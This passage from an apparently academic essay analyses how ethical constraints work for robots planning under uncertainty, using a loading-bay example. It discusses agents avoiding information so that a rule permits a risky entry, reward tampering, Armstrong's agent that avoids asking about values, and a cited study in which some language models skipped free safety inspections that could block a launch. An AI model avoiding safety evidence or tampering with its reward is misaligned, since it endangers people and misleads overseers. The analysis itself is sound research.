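Even a camera that was right 99.99 percent of the time would make no difference, because p would stay above zero. Suppose instead that the robot had a crude detector that reported "clear" in only 30 percent of empty bays and never in an occupied one. A "clear" report would reduce p to zero, and the robot could enter. Looking first would earn −1 + 0.24 × 10 = 1.4, compared with 0 for the detour. Under this rule, the detector is therefore more useful than a far more informative camera, because the robot can enter only after an observation that is impossible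 in an occupied bay according to the model.

The rule can also leave an agent with no permitted action, even when every state on its own has one. In the miners case, if any death is forbidden, rescuers who know which shaft the miners are in can comply by blocking it. Rescuers who do not know have no way to comply, because blocking either shaft may drown ten people and leaving both open drowns one.

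A per-belief limit replaces zero with a threshold δ, so that h(b, π(b)) ≤ δ. With δ = 0.05, the robot may enter after an "empty" report, when h is 0.042, but not before it. This limit is also easy to add to the linear programme, by setting x(b, a) to zero wherever h(b, a) is above δ. In the miners' case, a δ of 0.05 still rules out all three of the rescuers' options, which have probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 1 of causing a death. Whether the limit is zero or δ, the designer needs a fallback for such cases, for example taking the action with the lowest h.

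The Golden Rule of Nashed and colleagues also becomes a limit on each belief. If a collision has probability p and lowers a worker's value by 100, entering lowers the worker's expected value by 100p. With a tolerance of 5, the robot may enter when p is at most 0.05. Because p now comes from the robot's belief, an "empty" report can change whether the robot may enter.

### Choosing the threshold

Bramblett and Srivastava (2024), in *Belief-State Query Policies for Planning With Preferences Under Partial Observability*, study rules with adjustable thresholds on beliefs. They developed these rules to express users' preferences, but a per-belief limit has a similar form. One such rule might have the robot enter if p is at most θ, otherwise look if a look remains, and otherwise take the detour.

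They prove that the expected value of such a rule is piecewise constant in its parameters and is not a convex function of them. The loading bay shows why. With one look, the robot can only ever hold the beliefs 0.042, 0.2 and 0.586, so its behaviour changes only when θ passes one of these numbers. If the reward includes the penalty of 100 for a collision, the values are:

| θ | What the robot does | Value |
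| --- | --- | --- |
| below 0.042 | looks, then always takes the detour | −1 |
| 0.042 to just under 0.2 | looks, enters if "empty" | 2.80 |
| 0.2 or more | enters blind | −12 |

Setting the threshold θ to 0.05 or 0.19 produces identical behaviour, so small adjustments to θ usually don't show which way to move it. With a finite number of steps, however, there are only finitely many cases to compare. The published version, *Belief State Query Policies for User Aligned POMDPs* (2024), proves that its algorithms converge to the best behaviour that fits the user's rule.

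A planner can safely choose θ in this way only if the reward already includes the harm. If the reward for entering is always 10, the best θ for the task is 0.2 or higher, and the limit has no effect. When the threshold is itself the moral judgement, someone has to set it independently of the task.

### Duties

Duties are the easiest framework to rewrite, because their penalties are already numbers that the agent can average. If an action at belief b neglects duties in the next state s′, its expected penalty is

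c(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) Σ φ(δ, s′)

where δ here stands for a duty and the last sum covers the duties neglected in s′. The total expected penalty of a policy is then

J(b) = c(b, π(b)) + Σₒ Pr(o | b, π(b)) J(bₐₒ)

with a = π(b). The original principle averages the penalty over the possible starting states. The initial belief supplies the weights for that average, so the principle becomes J(b₀) ≤ τ.

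For any fixed plan, J is linear in the belief for the same reason that the plan's reward is, so each plan has a second alpha vector for penalties. The robot described earlier has a duty of care (penalty 20 for driving at a person) and a duty of promptness (penalty 2 for a detour). If it looks once and enters only after "empty", its expected penalty is 0.15 × 2 = 0.3 in an empty bay, from false alarms, and 0.15 × 20 + 0.85 × 2 = 4.7 in an occupied bay. At p = 0.2, the expected penalty is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 4.7 = 1.18.

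This is the lowest expected penalty the robot can achieve with one look. Entering without looking has a penalty of 4, and the detour has a penalty of 2. A robot with perfect sensors could get its penalty down to 0.4, well within a tolerance of 1, but no policy with one noisy look can meet that tolerance. With two looks, the robot can lower its penalty to 0.925 by entering only after two "empty" reports. A designer who reuses a tolerance from a fully observed model may therefore build a system that cannot meet it, and better sensing may fix the problem without changing the ethics.

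Averaging also leaves the penalties dependent on the state that results, so a robot that drives blind into an empty bay counts as having neglected no duty. Many people would say that it neglected a duty to check. To represent that duty, the designer has to attach a penalty to the belief, such as 20 for entering whenever p is above 0.1. Blind entry would then incur the penalty every time instead of one time in five. A penalty that jumps at a threshold is not linear in the belief, so the planner needs the methods for belief-dependent rewards.

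### Virtue when the exemplar can see the bay

The rule based on virtue ethics permits an action in a state only if a moral exemplar took that action there. Translated literally, it would permit an action at a belief only if an exemplar took it at exactly that belief. But belief space is continuous, and any set of records contains only finitely many beliefs. Suppose a careful driver started with a belief of 0.21 and the robot started with 0.2. After one "empty" report from the same camera, the driver's belief would be 0.045 and the robot's would be 0.042. The two never match, so the robot has no permitted action even though the driver held almost the same belief.

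One way around this is to find the most likely state and do what the exemplar did there. The records don't need to mention beliefs. At p = 0.2, the most likely state is "empty", and the careful driver enters empty bays, so the robot drives in without seeing whether anyone is there. It has a one-in-five chance of driving at a person, a risk the careful driver never took.

Other ways of combining the same records also fail. If the robot is allowed only actions the driver took in every possible state, it is allowed no action at all, because the driver entered empty bays and avoided occupied ones. If it is allowed any action the driver took in at least one possible state, it can enter or take the detour but still isn't allowed to look. Checking never appears in the records because a driver who can see into the bay has no reason to stop and check.

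A robot can also go wrong by copying how often the driver enters. The driver enters 80 percent of the time and never hits anybody. If the robot's data do not include what the driver saw, it learns to enter 80 percent of the time whether or not anyone is there. A person is there 20 percent of the time, so the robot drives at someone in 0.8 × 0.2 = 16 percent of runs.

### Virtue with beliefs in the record

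Matching the robot's belief to a nearby one requires records of what an exemplar did when unsure. Suppose the driver entered at p = 0.01, stopped to look at p = 0.16 and took the detour at p = 0.6. The robot may then take any action that the driver took at a belief within a distance ε of its own.

With ε = 0.05, the robot must look when its belief is 0.2, may enter at 0.042 and must take the detour at 0.586, which is sensible. With ε = 0.02, it has no permitted action at 0.2. With ε = 0.2, its initial belief counts as close to 0.01, so it may enter without looking. The choice of ε therefore matters as much as the choice of exemplar. Distance between probabilities is also a poor measure of moral similarity. The beliefs 0.001 and 0.041 are as far apart as 0.5 and 0.54, but in the first pair one risk is 41 times the other.

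The third version records an exemplar who shares the agent's uncertainty. The driver could operate the robot remotely, with the same starting information and only the robot's camera to see through. A careful driver would then look first, enter after "empty" and take the detour after "occupied", so the records now include looking as part of what a careful person does. Because the driver and the robot start from the same information and receive the same kinds of report, they can reach only the same three beliefs, and exact matching works again.

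This version comes closest to the theory, under which the agent should do what a virtuous person would do in its circumstances, including its inability to see the state. But it needs new demonstrations for each sensor and each starting belief, and the people who give them may not reason as the robot does. A driver who hears an alarm from a camera that is right 85 percent of the time may think the bay is 85 percent likely to be occupied, when the correct figure is 59 percent. The recorded action then suits a belief of 85 percent, but the robot stores it as the action for a belief of 59 percent.

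### What each version gives up

The price of morality here is the expected reward, calculated at the initial belief, that the robot loses by following a rule. With no rule, it would earn 10.

| Rule | Best permitted policy | Value | Price | Harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forbidden states, zero-probability rule | detour | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Forbidden states, per-belief limit of 0.05 | look first | 6.1 | 3.9 | 0.03 |
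| Duty of care, expected harm at most 0.05 | enter blind 12 percent of the time, otherwise look first | 6.56 | 3.44 | 0.05 |
| Virtue, most likely state | enter blind | 10 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Virtue, nearby belief with ε = 0.05 | look first | 6.1 | 3.9 | 0.03 |
| Virtue, exemplar with the same camera | look first | 6.1 | 3.9 | 0.03 |

Three of the rules lead to the same behaviour, although they come from two theories. The three versions of virtue ethics lead to different behaviour. In this example, how a designer translates a theory matters more than which theory it is.

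Giving up little reward is not evidence of a good translation, since the translation that gives up none is also the most dangerous. It helps to compare the reward each translation gives up with the harm it prevents. Looking first instead of entering blind gives up about 23 units of reward per collision prevented, the exchange rate from the linear programme. Taking the detour instead of looking first gives up another 6.1 units to prevent the last 0.03 collisions, or about 203 units per collision. Someone who thinks a collision is worse than losing 203 units, the reward for about 20 deliveries, should still prefer the detour, but someone who adopts the zero-probability rule never has to consider this figure.

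Each rule would reduce the robot's reward even with perfect sensors. A robot that could see into the bay and never drove at anyone would earn 8, a loss of 2. The noisy camera adds a further loss of 8 under the zero-probability rule, but only 1.9 under the per-belief limit. Under the cap of 0.05 on expected harm, a robot that could see into the bay would drive at a quarter of the people it saw and earn 8.5, so the camera accounts for 1.94 of the total loss of 3.44. Better sensors could recover the losses due to the camera, though under the zero-probability rule a better camera recovers nothing until its "empty" reports are infallible.

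Svegliato and colleagues define the price as the largest loss in any state, which is less informative when applied to beliefs. When the robot is certain that a person is there (p = 1), it loses 10 under any rule that stops it from driving at them. The zero-probability rule and the per-belief limit therefore have the same maximum price of 10, even though the per-belief limit lets the robot make most of its deliveries.

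### When the hidden fact is what is right

In all these versions, the agent knows the ethical rule but is unsure of the physical facts. In *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016) instead assume that there is one true ethical utility function, which the agent should maximise but cannot see. They make this function part of the hidden state of a POMDP, so the agent holds a single belief about both the world and what is right in it.

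Earlier systems needed their designers to specify more of the ethics in advance. MedEthEx learned from example dilemmas which medical duty takes precedence, but its designers had to list the duties. The 2020 survey *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* also describes a design in which an ethical principle is a finite set of logical formulae, and an agent whose plans all violate some principle picks the least unethical plan. Abel and colleagues object that rule-based systems of this kind cannot reason about conditions that nobody encoded, or learn about ethics while acting.

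*Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (Ramanayake and Nallur, 2024) cites empirical studies in which ethical requirements vary widely and differ by region, and concludes that no single robot can suit every place. This is a practical reason to leave some of the answer open. A robot that arrives in a new place could treat the local requirements as one more thing it has not yet observed.

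At the loading bay, suppose a collision is worth either −100 or −1,000, with equal probability, and the reward again includes this penalty. Each state is now a pair, such as "occupied, −1,000". After one "empty" report, entering is worth 5.35 if the penalty is −100 and −32.7 if it is −1,000. The average is −13.7, so the robot takes the detour. Asking a supervisor which penalty applies would give the robot information about the state, just as looking into the bay does. The robot would then enter only if the penalty were −100, so asking would be worth 0.5 × 5.35, or about 2.7.

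### Cake or Death

Abel and colleagues demonstrate this with Cake or Death, a problem Stuart Armstrong devised in 2015. An agent thinks baking cakes and killing people are equally likely to be ethical. It can bake one cake, kill three people, or ask a companion who knows the answer. Baking has a utility of 1 if baking is ethical, killing has a utility of 3 if killing is ethical, and everything else has a utility of 0.

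| Policy | If baking is ethical | If killing is ethical | Expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bake | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Kill | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Ask, then do what is ethical | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The agent should ask first. Armstrong used the problem to show how a different design can fail. His agent maximises a mixture of the possible utility functions, each weighted by the current probability that it is right. Suppose the agent judges every plan by today's mixture, which values baking at 0.5 and killing at 1.5. If it asks, it is equally likely to end up baking or killing, so it values asking at the average, 1. It therefore prefers to kill people without asking, because an answer might lead it to bake instead.

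In the POMDP, the objective stays the same and only the agent's belief about the hidden state changes, so the agent cannot make its objective easier by avoiding the question. The POMDP also differs from Armstrong's design because the companion's answer depends on the hidden state, so an agent that is certain of the answer is also certain of the state. In Armstrong's design, the model of values and the model of the world can be separate, so an agent might be certain that the companion will answer "cake" and still give both possibilities equal probability.

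Nick Bostrom raised a related objection to reinforcement learning in *Superintelligence* (2014), arguing that a sufficiently intelligent agent would tamper with its own reward signal. Abel and colleagues reply that this applies to agents that try to maximise the reward they observe. An agent that knows its reward function evaluates plans by that function, so changing the signal does not make a plan score higher. The same reasoning covers tampering with the companion. A companion who always answers "death" gives the agent no information, so the agent's belief stays at 50–50. This holds only if the agent's observation model correctly represents the tampering.

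The example also shows how much the approach depends on its inputs. Without a companion to ask, the agent kills, and it would do so whenever it thought killing was more than 25 percent likely to be ethical. Abel and colleagues argue that their agent would not perform horrible medical experiments to find out whether they are unethical, because it avoids gathering information when doing so risks a very bad outcome. But the agent estimates that risk from its current belief, so if that belief is badly wrong at the start, the experiments will not look risky.

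Comparing 1 with 3 assumes that the two utility functions share a scale, and this assumption matters just as much. If the designer had written the second function in units ten times larger, killing would have had a utility of 0.3 and an expected utility of 0.15, and an agent with nobody to ask would have baked. The companion's answers can't correct this because they reveal only which function is true, not how the functions compare.

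### The burning room

In the second experiment, a person sends a robot to fetch an object from a room that may be on fire. The robot does not know whether the person cares more about the object or the robot. A short route leads through the fire, which destroys the robot with probability 0.7. A long route avoids the fire, but the object has a 0.05 probability of burning before the robot arrives. Fetching the object is worth 10 by the short route and 6 by the long one. Asking a question subtracts 0.5. Losing the robot subtracts 20 if the person prefers the robot and 5 otherwise, and losing the object subtracts 10.

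Abel and colleagues give these values when there is a fire (here without discounting):

| The person prefers | Long route | Short route | Ask first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the robot | 5.7 | −11 | 5.2 |
| the object | 5.7 | 6.5 | 6.0 |

By the paper's own numbers, asking during a fire is best only when the probability that the person prefers the object is between about 0.63 and 0.97, although the paper concludes that the robot should ask whenever there is a fire. If the two preferences are equally likely, for example, asking is worth 5.6 on average and the long route is worth 5.7.

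The values are also inconsistent with the stated rewards. The 5.7 leaves out the loss of 10 when the object burns. Including it lowers the long route's value to 5.2, which makes asking slightly better at even odds, 5.35 to 5.2. The −11 is calculated as if the object is lost along with the robot, but the 6.5 as if it survives. If it is always lost, the short route is worth at most −0.5 and asking is pointless. Whether this robot should ask depends on details the example leaves open, but the experiment still illustrates the method of asking about someone's values only when the answer could change the robot's plan enough to justify asking.

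Both problems include a companion who knows the truth and reports it perfectly. Abel and colleagues call the agent's question to this companion an abstraction and suggest replacing it with methods that infer values from demonstrations, feedback or ordinary language. They list the choice of who should teach the agent as an open problem. One person could take responsibility for everything it learns, or it could learn each person's preferences and maximise some combination of them. Choosing that combination is an ethical decision, and the hidden state does not include the answer.

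### Checking what an agent has learned

An agent can also learn under obligations that the designer states separately. In *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024) express these obligations in a logic and provide two algorithms. One checks whether a trained agent has the right obligations, and the other modifies an existing policy until it meets them. They argue that using logical statements makes trade-offs more transparent than adjusting rewards does. They illustrate the algorithms on small grid worlds and on simplified models of learned neural-network policies.

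A policy for the loading bay could go through the same two steps. "Enter blind" fails an obligation to keep the risk of each entry below 0.05, and the smallest repair is to have the robot look first and take a detour if there is an alarm. But the check has to run on a model whose states are beliefs. In a model whose states are "occupied" and "empty", a policy can satisfy the obligation "never enter an occupied bay" even though the robot cannot carry it out.

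### What moral reasoning demands of a computer

Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, asks which moral problems minds and machines can solve with the time and memory they have. An optimal solution to a POMDP accounts for the value of information, so in theory it determines when an agent should stop learning and act. But finding that solution is intractable in general, and reasoning about other agents is harder still when their goals and strategies are hidden too.

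Stenseke does not conclude from worst-case results alone that learning agents are unworkable, because much depends on how the designer represents the task, including the number of states and actions, and on how much feedback the environment provides. For example, a robot that may look once into each of 20 bays ends up with one of three beliefs about each bay. That makes 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, combinations, too many for any exemplar to demonstrate. But if the bays are independent and a careful driver would treat each one separately, three demonstrations are enough, one for each belief.

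The frameworks also require different calculations. To apply the zero-probability rule to an action, an agent only needs to know which states are still possible. To apply a per-belief limit, it needs the probabilities of those states, but it can check each belief separately. To apply an expected-cost limit, it has to evaluate the whole policy from the start. Matching a recorded exemplar takes almost no computation when the agent acts, because people have already done the work.

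Planners have to approximate on large problems, so Abel and colleagues propose using solvers with guaranteed error bounds to keep an agent close to optimal ethical behaviour. These bounds limit the loss of expected utility, but they don't necessarily limit wrongdoing. In Cake or Death, a solver accurate to within 0.5 may return the policy of killing without asking, because its expected utility is 1.5 and the best possible is 2. Half the time, that policy kills three people when the right act was to bake a cake.

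## Can an agent satisfy a rule by avoiding information?

A per-belief limit applies to what the robot believes when it acts. But the robot partly controls that belief, because it decides whether to look. If looking could produce a report that makes a permitted entry forbidden, the robot may get more reward by not looking. Suppose from here on that looking carries no penalty and that the robot may look at most once.

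### Good's theorem

An agent that only maximises expected reward never gains by refusing free information. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967). He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer to bet on a probability based on more evidence when one based on less can be calculated just as correctly. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces earlier versions of Good's answer to Frank Ramsey, L. J. Savage and Hosiasson, a Polish logician who published hers in 1931.

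For each report o and action a, let

f(o, a) = Σₛ b(s) O(o | s, look) R(s, a)

This is the part of the expected reward of a that comes from cases where the report is o. Adding it up over all reports gives the ordinary expected reward, r(b, a). The proof then takes three steps:

1. Let a\* be the best action without looking. Its value is Σₒ f(o, a\*).
2. After any report o, the agent can still take a\*. The best action at that point is therefore at least as good: maxₐ f(o, a) ≥ f(o, a\*).
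3. Adding this up over all reports gives Σₒ maxₐ f(o, a) ≥ Σₒ f(o, a\*). The left side is the value of looking first, and the right side is the value of not looking.

The two sides are equal only if a\* is still among the best actions after every report. With a collision priced at −100, the loading bay gives:

| Action | Part from "empty" | Part from "occupied" | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
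| Enter | 3.8 | −15.8 | −12 |
| Detour | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best action after each report | 3.8 | 0 | 3.8 |

Without looking, the robot has to choose one row, and the better one is worth 0. Looking lets it take the best entry in each column, which raises the value to 3.8.

The theorem assumes that the agent updates by Bayes' rule and that looking does not affect anything else the agent cares about. The second condition would fail if, for example, the robot's approach startled a worker into its path. Schwarz calls the unqualified conclusion "clearly false" in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*.

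### How a per-belief limit breaks the theorem

Suppose the reward no longer includes harm, so entering always earns 10, and a rule forbids the robot to enter when the probability of a person is above 0.25. At a probability of 0.2, the robot may enter without looking. If it looks first and gets an "occupied" report, the probability rises to 0.586 and it must take the detour.

| Policy | Value | Harm |
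| --- | --- | --- |
| Enter without looking | 10 | 0.2 |
| Look, then enter if the rule allows it | 0.71 × 10 = 7.1 | 0.03 |

Looking has no penalty of its own, but it lowers the value by 2.9, so the best permitted policy is to drive in without looking. This raises harm from 0.03 to 0.2. By looking, the robot could have prevented the extra collisions at a loss of about 17 units of reward each, which is less than the reward for two deliveries.

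The proof fails at step 2 because entering, the best action without looking, is no longer available after an "occupied" report. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) finds the same condition for an agent that has a set of probabilities instead of one and judges each plan by its lowest expected value. Free information can hurt that agent too, but only when the agent cannot fall back on a policy that ignores what it learns.

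Operations researchers met the problem decades ago. Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, gave an example with a chance constraint in which information had negative value, and perfect information was worth even less than a sample. The loading bay can reproduce this with a poor detector, one that notices only half the people in the bay but never raises a false alarm:

| Sensor | Chance that the robot may enter | Value | Harm |
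| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 1 | 10 | 0.2 |
| poor detector | 0.9 | 9 | 0.1 |
| perfect sensor | 0.8 | 8 | 0 |

Jagannathan later replaced the constraint with a utility function, and the anomaly disappeared. In *Response to “Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models”*, LaValle objected that this solves a different problem and so does not refute Blau. The same objection applies to the robot. If the designer keeps the limit but also subtracts more than about 17 for each collision, the robot will look because of that penalty, which the limit was meant to make unnecessary.

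One could defend the limit by arguing that a designer who sets it at 0.25 has accepted a risk of 0.2. No matter how the robot gathers evidence, its chance of a collision on one entry cannot exceed 0.25. But a designer might accept a risk of 0.2 when nobody can reduce it and still object to a robot that could remove most of that risk without giving anything up but doesn't.

### Choosing which beliefs to hold

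As noted earlier, an exact Bayesian agent cannot expect a look to make the bay seem safer on average. This holds for any sensor it might choose:

Σₒ Pr(o | b, look) bₒ(s) = Σₒ O(o | s, look) b(s) = b(s)

because the probabilities of the reports add up to 1 in every state. Economists call a set of possible later beliefs with the right average "Bayes-plausible", the term used in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024).

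The average belief does not determine how often the belief crosses a threshold. Under the limit, the robot's reward at a belief is 10 up to 0.25 and 0 above it. This step function is not convex, so spreading the belief out can raise or lower the average reward. A robot at 0.2 may already enter, so looking can only lower its expected reward. At a busier bay, where the initial probability is 0.3, the robot may not enter without looking, so it has a reason to look. With probability 0.64, the report is "empty", which lowers the probability that the bay is occupied to 0.07 and allows the robot to enter.

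The robot would gain even more from a worse sensor. Suppose a detector reports "clear" in every empty bay but also misses 77 percent of people. At the busier bay, it reports "clear" 93 percent of the time, and the probability that a person is there is then 0.248, just within the limit. The robot earns 9.3 instead of the 6.4 it would earn with its camera, and harm rises from 0.045 to 0.23. Its beliefs are correct throughout, but it has chosen evidence that will usually permit what it was going to do.

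People can also keep up biased beliefs. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* notes that this is much easier when everyone around them shares the bias. An exact Bayesian agent cannot do this, so it can influence its beliefs only through what it observes.

### Culpable ignorance

Holly Smith's article *Culpable Ignorance* (1983) describes a doctor who gives a premature baby too much oxygen and blinds it. He did not know of the danger because he had not read the medical journal that explained it. Smith distinguishes the earlier failure to find out, which she calls the "benighting act", from the harmful act the agent later commits in ignorance. It is easy to blame the doctor for not reading the journal, but harder to say whether he is also to blame for the blindness, since he did what seemed best at the time. If he is not, he is no more blameworthy than a colleague who skipped the same journal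 but never had to treat such a baby.

Michael Zimmerman (1997) and Gideon Rosen (2004) argue that blame for an ignorant act must trace back to an earlier time when the agent knowingly did wrong. People would then rarely be to blame for ignorant acts, because most who fail to inform themselves do not realise they are doing anything wrong. William FitzPatrick (2008) replies that agents can be to blame if they could reasonably have been expected to find out.

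At the loading bay, the benighting act is choosing not to look. The per-belief limit applies only to the later entry, and evaluates it using the belief that this choice left in place. The doctor may only have been careless, but the planner compared both policies and chose not to look because a report might have stopped the delivery. A robot's designer can be blamed even if the robot cannot. A designer who saw this calculation, recognised the extra risk as wrong and deployed the robot anyway would meet even Zimmerman and Rosen's standard for blame.

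### Experiments on chosen ignorance

In 2007 Dana, Weber and Kuang published an experiment that gives people a choice much like the robot's. One participant chooses between option A, which pays them $6, and option B, which pays them $5. The choice also determines what a second, passive participant gets. A coin toss has settled which of two games they are playing:

| | A pays (chooser / other) | B pays (chooser / other) |
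| --- | --- | --- |
| Interests conflict | 6 / 1 | 5 / 5 |
| Interests agree | 6 / 5 | 5 / 1 |

When participants knew that their interests conflicted with another person's, 74 percent gave up a dollar so that the other person would get four more. In another condition, the other person's payments were hidden, but participants could reveal them for free by clicking a button. Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, report that 44 percent did not click. Among those whose interests did conflict, only 37 percent gave up the dollar.

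Good's theorem makes this puzzling. Suppose someone values each dollar for the other person at w dollars of their own. They will choose B in the conflict game if w is above 0.25. If they don't find out which game they are in, their best choice is A, worth 6 + 3w on average. Finding out first is worth 5.5 + 5w on average, which is more whenever w is above 0.25. So people who would choose fairly if they knew the game should want to find out which one it is.

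A rule with a threshold explains the behaviour better. Someone might refuse the extra dollar when taking it would certainly hurt the other person, but take it when the chance of harm is 50%. That person earns $6 without looking and $5.50 on average after looking. The other person gets $3 on average in the first case and $5 in the second.

Clicking a button takes some effort, and people tend to judge omissions less harshly than acts. Larson and Capra's *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2009) therefore repeated the experiment with two folders, one marked "reveal" and one "do not reveal", so both choices took the same effort. Not even the experimenters knew who had chosen what. Of the choosers, 53 percent opened the "do not reveal" folder, and all of them took the $6. Fair choices in the conflict game fell from 78 to 22 percent. These percentages are imprecise because only 54 students took part,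 half of them as passive recipients. Unlike in the original experiment, most of those who looked and found a conflict also took the $6, so avoiding the information explains only part of the drop.

Larger samples show a similar rate of avoidance and a smaller effect on behaviour. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu and colleagues, 2023), a meta-analysis covering 6,531 participants, found that 40 percent avoided information that was easy to get. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when participants could avoid the information than when they were given it automatically. Grossman and Hua pooled 14 studies of the original game and found an avoidance rate of 45 percent, but the rate ranged from 16 to 73 percent across studies, and some studies found no effect. Some participants may also have just been inattentive.

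Researchers disagree about why people avoid information. Fahrenwaldt, tho Pesch and colleagues (2024), in *What's moral wiggle room?*, criticize the original paper for not specifying a mechanism and distinguish three: damage to one's image in the eyes of others, a change in what seems socially acceptable, and anticipated guilt. The robot avoids looking even though none of these apply to it. Hua (2026), in *Moral Decision-Making Without Self-Image*, has registered a study in which a language model will play the same game, to test whether avoidance depends on having a self-image to protect.

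Tafveez (2026), in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, has already run a related test on four language models. Each had to decide whether to inspect safety evidence before launching a system. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failure lost 150 and cancelling earned 0. In a set of 50 scenarios, the models inspected as follows:

| Condition | GPT-5.5 | o3 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
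| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inspection is free | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Inspection costs 60 points | 33% | 18% | 72% | 32% |
| Free, but a finding must be fixed and may delay or cancel the launch | 100% | 40% | 100% | 90% |
| Free, and a finding must be fixed, with no threat of cancellation | 100% | 86% | 100% | 96% |

A model that skips an inspection costing 60 points is not necessarily avoiding information. If every problem led to a failed launch, the inspection would be worth its cost only when a problem was more than 40 percent likely. The third row is closer to the loading bay, because the evidence is free but may block the reward. Only o3 often avoided that evidence. Tafveez concludes that the models mostly respond to costs and threatened payoffs, not to the duties that knowledge brings, and sees little sign of strategic ignorance. But the robot also responds only to a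 threatened payoff, and that is enough to make it drive in without looking. Tafveez chose some of the scenarios because models had rarely inspected in them before, so the percentages do not estimate how often these models inspect in general.

### Remedies and their costs

Each of these changes makes the loading bay robot look, at least most of the time:

| Rule | Best permitted policy | Value | Harm |
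| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Per-belief limit of 0.25 alone | enter blind | 10 | 0.2 |
| Limit lowered to 0.05 | look first | 7.1 | 0.03 |
| Limit of 0.25, and expected harm at most 0.05 | enter blind 12 percent of the time, otherwise look first | 7.44 | 0.05 |
| Limit of 0.25, and a duty to look | look first | 7.1 | 0.03 |
| Limit of 0.25, and no more harm than the best-informed policy | look first | 7.1 | 0.03 |

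With a lower threshold, the robot still has an incentive not to look, but in places where a person is less likely to be present. At a quiet bay where the probability of a person is 0.04, a robot with a limit of 0.05 may enter without looking and earn 10. Looking first would be worth only 8.2, because an alarm would raise the probability to 0.19, which is above the limit, and the robot could not enter. The robot therefore does not look, and over 1,000 such bays it hits 40 people on average, instead of the 6 it would hit if it looked first. Only a threshold of zero removes the incentive. If the robot's belief assigns harm zero probability, no report can change that, so a permitted action stays permitted and step 2 of the proof holds again. But a threshold of zero is the zero-probability rule, and under that rule a robot with a noisy camera never enters.

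Replacing the per-belief limit with an expected-cost limit restores Good's theorem. The new limit applies to the whole plan from the start, so the robot can always ignore a report without using more of its allowance. With a cap of 0.05, a free look raises the best value from 2.5 to 7.44. But this limit also lets the robot drive in after an alarm, and in this example it can reach the full 7.44 by doing so after 12 percent of alarms. Keeping both limits prevents this but brings back some avoidance, because the robot uses its spare allowance to skip the look. A cap of exactly 0.03 would stop the avoidance, but to choose it the designer must know in advance how much risk a careful robot would leave, which differs from bay to bay.

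**A duty to look when looking reduces the reward only slightly** addresses the benighting act directly. If a look reduces the reward by 1, the robot gives up about 23 units of reward for each collision prevented, as calculated earlier. The designer must decide whether that loss is small enough, which again requires an exchange rate between harm and reward. The duty also needs a stopping point, because a robot that must keep looking while any risk remains will never enter. Finally, it needs a standard for what counts as looking, because a robot that can choose its sensor will use the detector that misses half the people, earning 9 and causing harm of 0.1.

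A designer can prevent some information avoidance by making the camera report automatically. Grossman and Hua describe an experiment in which participants chose ignorance much less often when revealing the information was the default. A robot's designer can go further and remove the option to decline, but the robot may still be able to approach from an angle where the camera captures little.

**Comparison with the best-informed policy** sets the cap on harm separately for each situation. The planner first works out what the robot would do if it took every free look and then earned as much as the per-belief limit allowed. The harm from that policy becomes the cap, so the designer does not have to guess a number. At the original bay the cap is 0.03, and blind entry fails. At the quiet bay the cap depends on the per-belief limit. With a limit of 0.05, the cap is 0.006 and blind entry fails there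 too. With a limit of 0.25, the robot may enter even after an alarm, so the cap is 0.04 and blind entry passes. However, the planner has to solve the problem twice, which takes a lot of computation when solving it once is already hard. The designer also has to decide which information counts as available: the camera, a second camera across the yard, or a call to the supervisor. If the owner never fitted a camera, blind entry would pass at the original bay, because it would then be the best-informed policy that the limit allowed.

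## What happens when the belief is wrong or never written down?

A rule such as "do not enter if the probability of a person is above 0.05" protects people only if the robot's probability is correct. That probability can be wrong because the model of the world is wrong, or because the robot updates its belief only approximately. A trained policy may have no explicit belief, in which case there is no probability to compare with the limit.

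Suppose again that the robot at the loading bay may look once, that looking reduces its reward by 1, and that entering always earns 10. The per-belief limit is 0.05, so the best permitted policy is to look, then enter only if the report is "empty".

### A camera that is worse than the model assumes

Suppose the robot's model says that its camera is right 85 percent of the time, but a dirty lens has reduced this to 60 percent. The robot applies Bayes' rule correctly to the wrong numbers:

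| | According to the model (85%) | In fact (60%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of an "empty" report | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Probability of a person after "empty" | 0.042 | 0.143 |
| Probability of a person after "occupied" | 0.586 | 0.273 |
| Probability of a person after two "empty" reports | 0.0077 | 0.1 |
| Harm from looking once and entering after "empty" | 0.03 | 0.08 |

The robot calculates that it obeys the limit every time it enters, but each entry carries nearly three times the permitted risk. Over 1,000 deliveries, its model predicts that it will drive at 30 people, but it drives at 80. If its model used the true accuracy, the robot would need four more "empty" reports than "occupied" ones before it could enter.

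A much smaller error is enough to break the limit. The probability after one "empty" report stays below 0.05 only if the camera is right at least 83 percent of the time. If the camera's accuracy matches the model but the bay is occupied 25 percent of the time instead of 20, the probability also exceeds the limit, at 0.056.

An expected-cost limit fails in the same way. The policy that enters blind 12 percent of the time and otherwise looks first now causes expected harm of 0.094, above the cap of 0.05. The zero-probability rule is safe in this case because it depends only on which reports are possible, and both cameras sometimes miss people. It fails if the model wrongly treats something as impossible. The crude detector described earlier supposedly never reports "clear" in an occupied bay. If it does so one time in a hundred, the robot enters with a 0.8 percent chance of hitting someone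 while believing the chance is zero.

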